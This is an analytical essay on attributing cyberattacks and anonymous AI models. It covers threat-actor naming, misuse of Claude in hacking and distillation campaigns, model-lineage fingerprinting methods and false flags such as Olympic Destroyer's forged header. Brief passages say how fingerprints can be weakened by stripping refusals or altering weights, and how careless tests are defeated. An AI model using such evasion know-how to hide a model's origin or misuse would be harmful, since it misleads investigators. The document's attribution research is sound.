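Different writers at different times have called the SolarWinds hackers UNC2452, APT29, Cozy Bear, Nobelium and Midnight Blizzard. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) combined public lists of aliases to measure the problem. It collected 3,287 names and joined any two that a list treated as equivalent, which left 977 sets. About 62 percent of the sets contained only one name, while 2 percent contained 15 or more. The hacking groups with the most aliases tended to be those that the most companies had written about.

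The largest set of supposed synonyms had 514 names, far more than any real group could have. One link between the names "Dark Seoul" and "Bronze Edison" joined a set that included North Korea's Lazarus group to a much larger set of mainly Chinese ones. The combined set contained 131,841 pairs of supposed synonyms, and removing the link cut the number of pairs by almost 35 percent. A similar error joined APT28 and APT29, two Russian groups that had separately broken into the network of an American political party. The US government had used "Grizzly Steppe" for the activity of both, and one list recorded it as another name for APT29.

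Better record-keeping would fix errors like these, but it wouldn't give the companies the same evidence. Each company mostly sees its own customers' networks. Once an intrusion is over, a company that had no sensors on the affected network can't check another's findings. Customer confidentiality, national security law and commercial interest also discourage sharing evidence. Roa and colleagues point out that one company may see a single actor where another sees two, or none.

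One such disagreement concerned Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for hackers who had broken into American internet providers. In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported Microsoft's claim that Salt Typhoon was the same as the groups FamousSparrow and GhostEmperor. ESET's *Cyberespionage Attacks by the China-Aligned FamousSparrow Group in the United States* (2025) rejects this because FamousSparrow and GhostEmperor have few overlaps and many discrepancies. Trend Micro said it lacked the evidence to connect a group it tracks as Earth Estries with the news about Salt Typhoon.

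In June 2025 Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike announced a table matching their names for the same groups. CrowdStrike said that analysts from both companies had compared their information on more than 80 adversaries. The table is better than earlier public lists, whose compilers generally had to guess from published reports whether two companies meant the same group. A defender who reads about Cozy Bear, CrowdStrike's name for one group, can now look up Microsoft's reports on Midnight Blizzard with some confidence that they describe the same group.

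The table didn't create a common set of names, and Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says that wasn't the aim. Other companies also don't have to accept the table's matches. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* argues that a common standard is feasible, citing NATO's code names for aircraft, and that companies resist one partly because memorable names are good marketing. But NATO's members can photograph the aircraft they are naming, whereas security companies may disagree about whether they are looking at one group or two.

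Google was due to contribute to the table, but in July 2026 it created more names to match when it began replacing Mandiant's numbered names with its own two-word names. APT29 became Ice Relic, in which "Relic" stands for Russia. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) keeps the UNC labels for clusters in the early stages of investigation, and says that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible.

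### Anthropic's GTG labels

Anthropic gives similar labels to people who misuse its Claude models. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) introduced GTG-1002, which the company described as a Chinese state-sponsored group, without naming an agency or unit. By September 2026 the labels had five digits, and the malware catalogue Malpedia listed 37 of them for Anthropic's threat report that month.

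The labels cover more kinds of actor than Mandiant's. According to CyberScoop, the September report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The hackers included an activist with stolen access keys, criminals working for money and a state spy.

The Diamond Model can still describe these cases, but what belongs in each corner changes. When a hacker uses Claude to attack a hospital, Claude is part of the capability and the hospital is the victim. In a distillation campaign, Anthropic is the victim, and the infrastructure is the accounts, payment methods and servers behind the queries. The capability corner has also become less informative. Anthropic (2026) warned investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what recently took a skilled team.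 Investigators could rule out private hackers for Stuxnet because of the resources needed to build it, but the same reasoning now excludes fewer suspects.

Anthropic has tied some of the activity to named organisations, some more firmly than others. In the distillation cases, it named companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot outright of passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's. A Reuters story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that Anthropic linked the operators of another campaign to Alibaba, and described one hacking group's methods only as consistent with those of a known Russian group. Companies may be easier to name than spies because a distiller sells a product that investigators can compare with the stolen answers.

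AI companies are likely to share the security industry's problem of different companies giving the same actor different names. If one operator used both Claude and OpenAI's models, Anthropic and OpenAI would each see only the accounts and queries on their own models, and would probably label the operator differently. They would have to compare private logs to discover that both labels referred to the same operator.

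### Guessing who made an unnamed model

Developers sometimes test a new model in public before announcing it. In April 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. Many users suspected that OpenAI had made it. Its answers described it as OpenAI's, and unusual strings of characters affected it in the same way as models that use OpenAI's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. In May OpenAI confirmed that it had been testing its new model GPT-4o on the site under a nearly identical name.

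A year later two models from an undisclosed developer, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, appeared within days of each other on OpenRouter, the platform that later hosted Hunter Alpha. Users again correctly guessed that the developer was OpenAI, partly from the models' style. Both were early versions of GPT-4.1.

The users who wrongly attributed Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek relied partly on the model's description of itself. Such descriptions are particularly weak evidence of a model's origins, because a model trained on ChatGPT's answers may call itself ChatGPT. The tokenizer was a better clue, and was part of the reason one tester doubted that DeepSeek had made the model.

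Like Xiaomi, OpenAI soon came forward, so none of these cases tested outsiders against a developer who had removed the obvious clues.

### Two anonymous releases

Suppose that two capable models, A and B, appear a month apart on a download site with no maker's name. They have the same tokenizer and similar mannerisms, and the same account uploaded both. Before asking who made them, an analyst should ask whether they belong in one cluster. The likelihood ratio for each overlap then compares "one maker" with "two unrelated makers". (The numbers that follow are invented.)

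A shared tokenizer is weak evidence that A and B have the same maker if it comes from a popular family of open-weight models. If 30 percent of anonymous releases use that tokenizer, and a maker who has used it once has a 90 percent chance of using it again, then finding it in B after finding it in A is 3 times as likely if they have the same maker as if they don't (0.9 ÷ 0.3). If the tokenizer has not been seen elsewhere, an unrelated maker might have only a 2 percent chance of using it, perhaps by copying it from A, and the ratio rises to 45.

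Similar output style is almost no evidence that models A and B come from the same developer, because many developers train on answers from the same few leading models, and their models pick up the same habits. A and B could also share both a tokenizer and a style because they were fine-tuned from the same open-weight model, in which case an analyst who counted both would be counting one fact twice. It is safer to leave style out of the comparison.

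The shared account is much stronger evidence of a common maker, because somebody has to control its password. If one maker has a 60 percent chance of using the same account again, and two unrelated makers have a 2 percent chance of sharing one, then a shared account is 30 times as likely with one maker as with two.

If the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 20 that A and B have the same maker, the common tokenizer raises them to 3 to 20, a probability of 13 percent. Adding the account raises them to 90 to 20, or 82 percent. The account therefore justifies a provisional cluster, but the common tokenizer and the style alone would not. The rare tokenizer alone would give 69 percent, which is enough to record a suspected link but not to merge A and B.

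The analyst has to find out whose account it is before relying on it. A marketplace may list competing companies' unnamed models under its own account, and some enthusiasts repost other people's models. In either case the ratio falls to about 1. Even a private account identifies only the uploader. One party may have trained the original model, another fine-tuned it and a third uploaded it, much like the divided intrusions Cisco Talos describes. If the weights are available, the analyst can test whether A and B descend from the same model, but many unrelated makers start from the same open-weight models.

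The diamond also has fewer filled corners than it would for an intrusion. The tokenizer and the style both belong to the capability corner and the account to infrastructure, but a release has no victim whose identity might reveal what the maker wanted. The analyst should leave the adversary corner blank, give the pair a neutral name such as "Release Cluster 1", and record that the same party probably published both models.

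### When a label becomes an accusation

People who repeat a label tend to drop the doubts that came with it. The hacking group in Anthropic's September report used methods consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that this is Microsoft's name for a group the US government has linked to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. A reader could easily conclude that Russian intelligence had used Claude. That conclusion requires both that the hacking group was Midnight Blizzard and that Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that both were true would be only 64 percent.

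The same happens with criminal groups. British newspapers reported that a group called Scattered Spider had hacked the retailer M&S. Just Security points out that nobody knew at the time whether the hackers were Scattered Spider or the people who had earlier attacked casinos in Las Vegas.

Errors of this kind would do more harm in AI. A mistake about which cluster belongs to APT29 mainly inconveniences analysts, because APT29 has no customers and doesn't care about its reputation. An AI company could lose customers, investors or access to chips if someone wrongly attributed an anonymous model to it. Analysts of AI releases would therefore do better to copy Mandiant's UNC numbers than names like Typhoon and Relic, which indicate a country. They could record the suspected maker separately, with the evidence and a confidence level.

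Just Security objects to code names for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that names like Fancy Bear hide the responsible government from the public and that officials should say "Russia" when the evidence is clear. That is a good argument for dropping a code name once the attribution is solid, but it gives no reason to name a company earlier.

A wrong label is also hard to withdraw. Gordon urges researchers to update their reports and, in extreme cases, to retract them. But old names stay in use even after a correct merger, because analysts need them to find the original reports. Roa and colleagues found UNC2452 still listed alongside APT29, years after Mandiant had combined the two. If analysts named a cluster of models after the wrong company, people searching for that company would probably keep finding the accusation long after the analysts had withdrawn it.

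## Code similarity in malware and lineage in AI models

Analysts often group two intrusions together because their malware shares code. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a shared ancestor. If two anonymous releases descend from the same open-weight model, comparing their weights can usually show it. In both fields, though, the evidence links one file to another, and the analyst still has to identify who is responsible.

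### How analysts match malware

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing a single byte gives a completely different one, so hackers can defeat this check with almost no effort. Fuzzy hashing tolerates small changes better. A tool such as ssdeep cuts the file into pieces, computes a short code for each piece and joins the codes into one string. A small edit changes only part of the string, so the tool can score how similar two files are. Fuzzy hashing fails when hackers compress the file or build the same program with different settings, because the bytes then change throughout.

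Function matching still works after more of these changes. Software translates the malware back into machine instructions and divides them into functions, the small routines that make up a program. It then compares the branches, loops and constants in each function and ignores details that vary between builds. Analysts have to exclude functions from public libraries, or thousands of unrelated programs would appear related.

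Programmers also reuse encryption keys, passwords and stolen certificates for signing software. Two samples won't contain the same long random key by chance, so either one programmer wrote both or someone copied the key.

### WannaCry and the Lazarus group

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began to spread. It encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, demanded a ransom and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Three days later Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, posted on Twitter the identifiers of two malware samples and the positions of some matching code in them, with almost no explanation. One sample was an early version of WannaCry from February 2017. The other was Contopee, an older program that security companies had linked to the North Korean group Lazarus.

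The matching code helped both programs disguise their traffic as ordinary encrypted web connections. A computer that opens such a connection sends a list of the ciphers it can use, and the matching code built a plausible list from a table of 75 ciphers. The security company Symantec said it had seen this table only in Lazarus tools and in WannaCry.

How much that counts depends on how easily an outsider could have obtained the function. Suppose Lazarus would reuse it in 30 percent of its new tools. If an unrelated hacker had a 0.1 percent chance of using it, the likelihood ratio would be 300. If copying were common enough to raise that chance to 3 percent, the ratio would be only 10. (These numbers are invented.)

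Investigators therefore looked for other kinds of evidence. Symantec found Lazarus tools on computers that early versions of WannaCry had infected, and found servers that both the tools and WannaCry had used. The American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. The next year, American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. They cited the shared code, but also traced email accounts, social media accounts and internet addresses that connected the Lazarus operations to one another.

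Shared code does not prove a shared author. WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the American National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had leaked a month earlier, but nobody concluded that the agency had written WannaCry. Hacking groups also buy tools, share them with allies (as the groups known collectively as Winnti did) and hire the same programmers. Anyone who obtains a piece of malware can copy code from it to save time or to frame its author.

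### What a model inherits

Developers start a new model from random weights, and training adjusts them step by step. Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights, so the new weights keep much of the old structure. Some of that structure also survives more drastic changes, such as merging several models by blending their weights, pruning parts of the network, quantising the model by rounding its weights to save memory, or upcycling it by copying its layers into a larger model and training that further.

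A hacker can rewrite a function in an afternoon, but retraining a model until it shows no recognisable trace of its ancestor could cost nearly as much as training a new one, which would defeat the purpose of starting from someone else's model. Researchers therefore look for model fingerprints, which are measurable features of the weights or behaviour that a descendant is likely to keep.

### Comparing the weights

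The most direct tests need the weights of both models. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents one such test, MDIR. It uses a model's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token. In one small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, each list has 896 numbers. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling the 896 positions in the same way throughout the model would not change its behavior. Training does little to change this order, so a descendant tends to keep it, while a model that started from other random weights has a different one.

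MDIR takes the tokens that both models know and computes the rotation that best lines up one embedding table with the other. It then finds the shuffle of positions that comes closest to that rotation and measures how well the two agree. Call the result c. For identical tables c equals n, the number of positions. If the models are unrelated, the rotation is effectively random, and the chance p of getting a value as high as c is roughly at most

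p = n! × exp(−c² ÷ 2)

MDIR picks the best of n! possible shuffles, and searching so many makes a chance match more likely. The factor n! corrects for this. With 896 positions, c must exceed about 102 before p falls below 1.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on the small Qwen model after replacing its embedding table and tokenizer and training it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, too low to count as a match. After 12 billion tokens, c had risen to 325.9 and p was about 10^-20,806. More training made the ancestor easier to recognise because the new embeddings had to adapt to the inherited layers.

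Such a number rules out coincidence but not a mix-up of files, and it shows only that the models have a common starting point. To check this, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when their training data differed, but models that shared only their training data did not. The test therefore cannot detect ordinary distillation into a new model, which copies another model's answers but not its weights.

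MDIR also identified two small Llama models as pruned versions of a larger one, and detected several upcycled models. However, it cannot reconstruct a family tree. Given three related models, it doesn't show which two are closest or what their last common ancestor looked like. Investigators would need release dates or development records to work that out.

Other methods use the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Shuffling or rotating the weights leaves these values unchanged. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) combined each layer's singular values into one number and compared how that number changes from layer to layer in different models. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, the resulting similarity scores distinguished between models with a common base, models of different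 sizes in the same series, and independently trained models.

Models in the middle group, which are different sizes in the same series, share a developer's architecture and training methods but need not share any weights, so a resemblance between them is closer to evidence about who made them. It is not proof, because developers publish their methods and researchers change jobs, as the former DeepSeek researcher behind Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha did.

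### Looking inside a running model

An investigator can also run both models and compare their internal activity instead of their stored weights. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. They gave models 60 pairs of sentences that differed by a word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and the same sentence with "always", and recorded how the attention patterns changed. Related models generally scored above 0.98 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrelated families below 0.22.

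The method still detected lineage after heavy fine-tuning. Meta's CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens, scored 0.989 against Llama 2. An older method that compares the weights directly gave 0.53. Models that blended the weights of several parents scored above 0.95 with each parent.

A model can descend from another by inheriting its weights or by learning to imitate its predictions. FuseLLM's developers started from the weights of Llama 2 and trained them to imitate the combined predictions of Llama 2 and two other models. AttnDiff scored FuseLLM's similarity to Llama 2 at 0.996 and to each of the others at about 0.79. The older weight comparison also gave nearly 1 for Llama 2, but almost 0 for the others. Both results make sense, because only Llama 2 supplied weights but all three models shaped FuseLLM's behaviour. An accuser therefore has to specify whether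 they mean descent through weights or through imitation.

Unrelated models can also appear similar internally. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a measure that several fingerprinting methods use to compare models' internal states. For two unrelated sets of random data, with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, the measure gave a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. An earlier method, REEF, treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, but seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another even after the correction. One small Qwen model resembled a larger, unrelated Qwen model slightly more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version. Copies of the seven models with random weights scored much lower, which suggests that training on similar material makes models converge.

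Tang and colleagues propose comparing trajectories instead: how much each layer changes the internal state, how that change varies across layers, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. Two models may reach similar states by different trajectories, but descendants mostly followed their ancestor's trajectory.

A fingerprint that depends on one behaviour is easier to damage. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) measures how a model's internal state differs between harmful requests, which it should refuse, and harmless ones. Quantised models kept a similarity of at least 0.966 to their base model, and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. Pruning did more damage, and a pruned descendant of Llama 3.1 scored only about 0.3 against the other descendants. Similarity fell to about 0.5 when a model's refusals were removed, as hackers might do. Unrelated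 models stayed below 0.1, so even the weakened fingerprints were some evidence of lineage.

### Testing a model by its answers

Outsiders can see only a closed model's outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use a hypothesis test to assess whether one model was derived from another. They give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random fragments of text and count how often both choose the same next token. They avoid fragments with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would complete them the same way.

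Agreement alone is weak evidence of lineage, since unrelated models also agree fairly often. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They start from the null hypothesis that the suspect agrees with the proposed parent no more often than with a given control, and they infer a link only if they can reject this hypothesis for every control.

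Suppose that in 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with its possible parent 420 times and with the closest control 350 times. (These numbers are invented too.) The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(2 × 0.385 × 0.615 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

where 0.385 is the average rate of agreement. The observed difference of 0.07 is 3.2 times as large, which would happen by chance about once in 1,500 tests. With only 100 prompts and the same rates, it would happen about once in six tests and would prove nothing.

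In one of the two test collections, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of true parents found from 56 to 77 percent but reduced the share of matches that were correct from 95 to 92 percent. The larger sample picked up small similarities that were real but unrelated to descent. Two medical models, for instance, may agree because both learned medicine, so the controls need to include models with the same speciality. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 percent of the matches in the more varied collection were correct.

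Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) describe Stemma, a method that uses multiple-choice questions to get round differences in wording. It selects 40 questions on which the known model reliably and confidently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks. It then counts how often the suspect model makes the same mistakes. Scholars trace how old manuscripts are related in much the same way, through errors that one scribe copied from another.

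A fine-tuned version of a Qwen model chose the same option as the original on 32 of 40 random questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Shared right answers say little about lineage because unrelated models also give them, just as unrelated malware can contain code from the same public library. Shared mistakes are closer to the table of 75 ciphers.

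The same principle worked in a 2024 dispute. As Zhang and Goldstein recount, testers showed the model Llama3-V rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and asked for the modern characters. Few models could have learned to read them, so the answers helped show that Llama3-V's makers, a group of Stanford students, had copied the Chinese model MiniCPM.

### How far to trust the accuracy figures

| Test | Needs | Tested on | Related models found | False matches |
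|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR, from Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | 149 models from 7 bases | All | None |
| Refusal fingerprint, from Xu and Sheng | Internal states | 76 descendants of 6 families | All placed in the right family | None among 8 unrelated models |
| Next-token agreement, from Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | More than 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of declared matches |
| Stemma, from Zhang and colleagues | Answers from the suspect | 56 models in 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |

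These figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable. The first row uses LeaFBench, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as including fine-tuned, merged and distilled models. LeaFBench's 149 models descend from only seven ancestors, which form just 21 unrelated pairs, so hundreds of comparisons between the descendants add less information than they seem to. Xu and Sheng's perfect score covers quantised, fine-tuned and merged models, but not the pruned and distilled ones that did worse.

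Results also depend on how the tester prompts the models. Stemma retested the method of Nikolić and colleagues, measuring how often a related pair of models scored higher than an unrelated pair, where 50 percent is chance. When all models received plain text, the older method scored 98.8 percent, slightly more than Stemma's. When many models received their usual chat formatting, the older method fell to 55.6 percent, while Stemma's stayed at 96.7 percent. A company that runs a copied model behind its own hidden instructions may therefore defeat a careless test unintentionally.

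Some developers will deliberately hide a model's descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes changes to the weights that stop an earlier fingerprinting method from detecting descent. The paper's own tests give the exact chance that two independent models would resemble each other at least as closely as the pair being tested. Both answer-based tests in the table assume that the suspect model's owner has not prepared for them.

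### The many-candidates problem

With Hunter Alpha or any other anonymous model, an investigator may have no particular parent in mind and may simply test every known model. Suppose there are 500 candidates, none of them the true parent, and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is 500 × 0.01 = 5. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

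1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 percent

So an investigator who reports only the match, and not the other 499 tests, can make an innocent model look guilty almost every time.

Even if the true parent is among the 500 candidates, a match gives only a 15 percent probability that the matched model is the parent. Stemma finds 87.8 percent of related pairs and wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated ones, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 88. It raises a candidate's odds from 1:499 to 88:499.

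The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false match by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5 percent across 500 tests, each test must meet a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Nikolić and colleagues use a refinement called Holm–Bonferroni, which compares the strongest result with 0.05 ÷ 500, the next with 0.05 ÷ 499 and so on, and stops at the first failure. In a test like theirs, a difference that is just significant on its own would need about five times as many prompts to remain significant after the correction.

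Nikolić and colleagues also shorten the search. When there are many possible parents, their test first finds the model that agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, the test ends without a match. Otherwise, the test checks whether that model agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other candidate and control does.

No correction helps if the investigator cannot measure such small error rates. Stemma's 672 unrelated pairs are enough to estimate a false match rate of 1 percent, but not one of 1 in 10,000. Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, report perfect scores for another weight comparison on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Yet a test that wrongly matches 3 percent of unrelated pairs would have about a 6 percent chance of making no errors on 90 independent pairs, and would produce an average of 15 false matches among 500 unrelated candidates. MDIR avoids this problem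 by calculating its probabilities from theory, but this works only if the theory is correct.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that names a set of possible ancestors instead of a single one. The method measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect model's. It then tests whether the closest candidate is unusually close by shuffling the distances among the candidates 1,000 times and counting how often a candidate stands out as much by chance. If that happens in no more than 5 percent of the shuffles, the method adds the closest candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

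With enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor on the candidate list at least 95 percent of the time. In trials with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, it contained both in 96 percent of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The method therefore suits models with several ancestors, such as a fine-tuned version of a fine-tuned model. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often the set includes models that aren't ancestors, so the set is useful for finding leads but is weak evidence for an accusation. The guarantee also doesn't cover a parent that is missing from the candidate list.

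### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple fingerprint: the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four matrices that control attention, calculated for every layer. Standard deviation measures how widely the weights spread around their average, so each model has four curves showing how that spread changes from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, the correlations for most pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7.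 Yoon and colleagues also found close matches in other parts of the two networks, and showed that an earlier Qwen model, which Alibaba had openly made by upcycling another model, kept that model's curves.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Zhang (2025) reported that HonestAGI had also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it had followed the relevant standards in using other open-source code (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That is a reasonable explanation of the notice, which shows that Huawei used Alibaba's code for running a model. Developers often borrow such code, and it is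 separate from the model's weights.

The numerical evidence is harder to dismiss, but its strength is uncertain. Each point on a curve reduces a layer's millions of weights to a single number. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the points are not independent, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by accident. Twelve models also make 66 pairs, which increases the likelihood of finding a striking correlation by chance. Some Qwen models reached correlations of up to 0.9 with one another, which suggests that similar training methods may account for part of the resemblance. HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint*, a reply to critics, conceded that one or two overlaps could be coincidence but argued that Pangu had too many.

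Later tests of the method had mixed results. On LeaFBench, it found 99.2 percent of related models at a false match rate of 1 percent. Chen and colleagues, who tested a broader range of pairs, agreed that it gives high scores to models with a common base. But they found that it was poor at distinguishing independently trained models from models in the same series, and that the two groups' scores overlapped substantially around 0.92. (They rescaled the scores, so this isn't directly comparable with Pangu's 0.927.) One would therefore expect a high score if Huawei had upcycled Qwen, but its likelihood ratio is lower than HonestAGI's confident language suggested. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

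The accusers were hard to identify. The paper lists six names, but Zhang reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy survived. In an intrusion case, anonymous accusers and missing evidence would probably have ended the matter. Here both sets of weights were public, so anyone could repeat the calculation without trusting HonestAGI or Huawei.

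Even a proven match would not have meant that Huawei stole Alibaba's model, because Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that allows others to modify it. The serious charge was that Huawei had lied about training its model from scratch.

### From an ancestor to a responsible party

The Pangu case was unusual because everyone knew who had released the model, and only its ancestor was in dispute. When a release is anonymous, a lineage test can identify the ancestor, but finding out who modified it is harder. If the weights descend from Qwen, Alibaba trained the ancestor, but anyone who downloaded Qwen could have modified it. The match is equally probable whichever downloader is responsible, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

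Xu and Sheng tested a model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on answers from a DeepSeek model. If DeepSeek had released it anonymously, a weight comparison would have led investigators to Meta, which had nothing to do with the later training. If that training had taught the model to design weapons, blaming Meta would have been like blaming the National Security Agency for WannaCry. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against basing attribution on Stemma's scores alone, and recommend combining them with development records and other technical evidence.

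Lineage is better evidence of who built a model when few people had access to its ancestor. If an anonymous model descends from weights that a company never released, the suspects are the company, its staff, its partners and anyone who stole the weights. Investigators can then check access logs and look for signs of a break-in.

A highly capable model that matches nothing on a complete list of open-weight models may come from a new training run, which would leave few suspects. But the investigator would first have to rule out a missed match and an unpublished ancestor. The model might also have gained much of its ability through distillation, and the clearest evidence of that is in the account traffic of the company whose model supplied the answers.

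## False flags and planted signs of origin

Someone who releases a dangerous model anonymously can hide its ancestry and also plant evidence that someone else made it. Hackers have done this for years. The deception is called a false flag because warships used to fly another country's colours to fool an enemy. An interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017) recalls a French ship, the Sybille, that pretended to be British in the eighteenth century, and then describes modern versions, in which a state invents a group of activists to claim credit for its attack, makes the traffic seem to come from another country, or uses malware that investigators associate with someone else. The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics is unusually well documented because researchers showed exactly what the forger had copied.

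### The attack on the Winter Olympics

Preparations for the attack had begun by October 2017, when someone using the name Simon bought a server in Argentina through a Bulgarian reseller. From December, organisations connected with the Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, received emails with infected documents. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes one such email that appeared to come from South Korea's counter-terrorism centre. By 6 February 2018 the attackers were inside the network of a ski-resort hotel.

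They released a worm, later named Olympic Destroyer, on 9 February, a couple of hours before the opening ceremony. It collected passwords from each computer it reached, built a new copy of itself containing them, and used them to log in to other machines. Another component, the wiper, spent an hour destroying files on shared network drives, then deleted backups, disabled the computer's services and restarted the machine. The Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and Wi-Fi and display screens failed. At the hotel, the attackers had started the worm on the server that ran the ski gates and lifts. Officials said their own systems were working again within about 12 hours, according to Cisco Talos.

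Within days, researchers had found links to China, Russia and North Korea. The security company Intezer reported that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 percent of its code with a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group. The worm cleared logs and deleted backups in much the same way as NotPetya, a destructive worm that Britain blamed on Russia that same month. Two details pointed to North Korea's Lazarus group. One file name resembled those used in the group's theft from a Bangladeshi bank, and the worm's wiper, like one of the group's own, overwrote only the beginning of large files.

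Cisco Talos reviewed these suspects on 26 February and found that anyone could have produced most of the clues. The code shared with APT3 came from Mimikatz, a free password-stealing tool. Security companies had already published the Lazarus file names and described how its wiper worked. Olympic Destroyer also contained unused pieces of a public demonstration of EternalBlue, the leaked American attack on Windows. These may have been bait for analysts or remnants of an abandoned feature. Microsoft's security team said it had found a related leaked attack in the worm, then withdrew the claim a few days later.

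### The forged Rich header

Kaspersky had meanwhile found a much more impressive link to Lazarus. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs add a little-known record called the Rich header, which lists the tools that produced the program's parts and how many parts each tool produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper exactly matched one from a Lazarus wiper, and Kaspersky knew of no other file, harmless or malicious, that had it.

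Some of the company's researchers were still suspicious, because other evidence didn't fit. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters and never stored them in the malware itself, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained the password "123". North Korea also had no obvious reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

When the researchers compared the header with the rest of the wiper, they found that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus file. Kaspersky explained that the header fitted a small program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that toolkit came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header, which listed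 58 parts written in C, while the wiper's header listed 11.

The attackers apparently forgot to forge the Rich header in one version of the wiper, which someone in France uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. This version no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down. Its recorded build time was less than two hours after the attack on the hotels began, so Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had modified it in a hurry. The company announced the forgery on 8 March, as Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) reported.

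Exposing the forged header didn't show who had forged it. Kaspersky saw some resemblance to the Russian group APT28 in the attackers' choice of hosting and privacy services, but anyone with bitcoin could buy those services, and someone might have been framing APT28 too. Kaspersky also considered whether Lazarus had forged its own header so that researchers would discover the forgery and clear the group, but thought this a poor plan because Lazarus couldn't know how far researchers would look.

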